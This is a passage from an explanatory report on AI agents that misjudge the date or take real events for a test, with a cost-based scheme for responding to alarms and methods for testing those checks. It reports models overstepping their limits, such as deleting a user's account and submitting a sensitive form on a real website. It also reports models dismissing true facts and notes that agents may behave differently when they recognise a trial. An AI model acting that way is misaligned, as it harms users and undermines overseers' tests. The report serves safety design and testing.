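At one point the research model considered that the date it saw, in June 2026, might belong to a copy of the world set in the future. Other models have rejected correct dates in ordinary use. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model refused to believe it was 2025, according to Karpathy's post, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Its training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains. It accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologised once it could look things up.

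Some doubt was reasonable with only a user's word to go on. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by a newsletter writer, describes a case that is harder to excuse. The system's instructions gave the correct date, but the model thought that date was in the future and edited a factual newsletter about recent events as if it were fiction. An earlier user report, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes a coding session in which the model blamed correct 2025 dates on a faulty clock on the user's machine.

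Chatbots can make the same error about news. After the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation caused the confusion, as Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) notes that such products can look up current news but may not be optimised for it.

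A model can keep believing the wrong year because of how it explains the evidence, as well as because of a strong starting belief. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the year is 2024, then sees three independent signs that are each 20 times as likely if it is 2025. Together they shift the odds by a factor of 8,000 in favor of 2025, which leaves 2025 ahead by 8 to 1. But if the model attributes all three signs to a single cause, such as a test or a prank, they count for little, because that cause would produce all of them even if the year were 2024. More signs of the same kind won't change its conclusion either.

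One remedy is to correct the agent's starting belief about the date. Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, as reproduced on the website Tabbit, state both the current year and the month the model's knowledge ends. Knowing the cutoff gives the model a reason to expect unfamiliar events. People use a model for months or years after its training ends, so it should normally expect the current date to be well past its cutoff.

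No instruction can rule out that the agent is in a simulation, but the agent can compare the consequences of guessing wrong. It may fail an exercise if it treats a simulation as real, but it may harm people who never agreed to take part if it treats the real world as a simulation.

### Choosing a response by the cost of a wrong action

The same comparison can guide the response to any alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is real, $H$ the loss if the agent then acts on its wrong picture, $k_i$ the cost of response $i$, and $e_i$ the share of the loss that it avoids. The agent should choose the response with the lowest expected total,

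$$k_i + p\,(1 - e_i)\,H.$$

The table applies this to the purchasing agent, with $p = 1/12$. The costs and shares are invented for illustration, and an operator would have to estimate them for each kind of alarm.

| Response | Cost (€) | Loss avoided | Cheapest when a wrong order would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0% | under €0.80 |
| Read the source again | 0.02 | 30% | €0.80 to €29 |
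| Consult a second source | 1 | 70% | €29 to €240 |
| Take only reversible actions | 4 | 85% | €240 to €1,320 |
| Pause | 15 | 95% | €1,320 to €7,500 |
| Hand over to a person | 40 | 99% | over €7,500 |

If a second check has raised $p$ to one half, all the limits fall to a sixth of these values, and the agent should call a person for any order that could lose more than €1,250. The agent can also work down the list, rereading the source first and going further only if the conflict remains. But rereading doesn't help if the feed is frozen, so the agent should go straight to another source after an alarm from a canary signal.

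After an alarm, the agent should be limited to reversible actions, such as drafting an email without sending it or booking a room with free cancellation. Software should enforce this limit, because agents can misjudge what they are allowed to do. For example, Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account on a real company's system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

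Pausing is not always safe. A purchasing agent can wait until morning, but a car can't simply stop in a motorway lane, and a hotel's free cancellation period may expire while the agent waits. The cost $k_i$ has to include such losses. For a vehicle, the designers also need to choose a safe fallback in advance, such as slowing down.

The incident results suggest showing a person who takes over the tool results that caused the alarm before the agent's explanation of them, so that the person doesn't repeat the agent's mistake. A fresh copy of the model could give a quick opinion on the same results without the history, but it would lack any legitimate context that makes them harmless.

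### Testing the checks with known changes

A team can measure all this by changing things on purpose in a test copy of its system, where the agent's orders and messages go nowhere. For the purchasing agent, it could run the following trials:

- **Stale items:** freeze the stock database for a day, or change a supplier's address without announcing it.
- **Slow changes:** make the recorded stock drift from the true figure by a small amount each day, and repeat the trial at several speeds.
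- **Selective changes:** withhold the search results that favour one supplier, while leaving every remaining result genuine.
- **Controls:** run the agent with no change at all, and with harmless changes such as an equal price rise everywhere.

For each trial, the team records whether and when an alarm sounded, how far the picture was from the truth by then, and whether the agent's next action changed. The last of these needs its own measurement, because

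$$P(\text{harm avoided}) = P(\text{alarm}) \times P(\text{agent changes course} \mid \text{alarm}).$$

If a check detects 90 per cent of divergences and the agent heeds 40 per cent of warnings (as Mythos 5 did after three turns), the system stops only 36 per cent of them.

Small trials give imprecise estimates. If the checks catch 27 of 30 inserted changes, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 74 and 97 per cent. If 300 unchanged runs produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which in the opening example made eleven out of twelve alarms false.

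Most published trials insert one kind of change at a time. SpatialSTALE used outdated map claims, and POTEMKIN used false search results. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu paired harmful shifts with harmless ones, which let them show how often the ordinary tests raised alarms over harmless shifts. Anthropic's replays measured the response to a warning separately from its detection.

Trials can also miss the conditions that matter. Before the incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added one. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the trial, so the team should insert changes at random times during ordinary work. The trial should use copies of real data and an ordering system that accepts orders as usual but never sends them.
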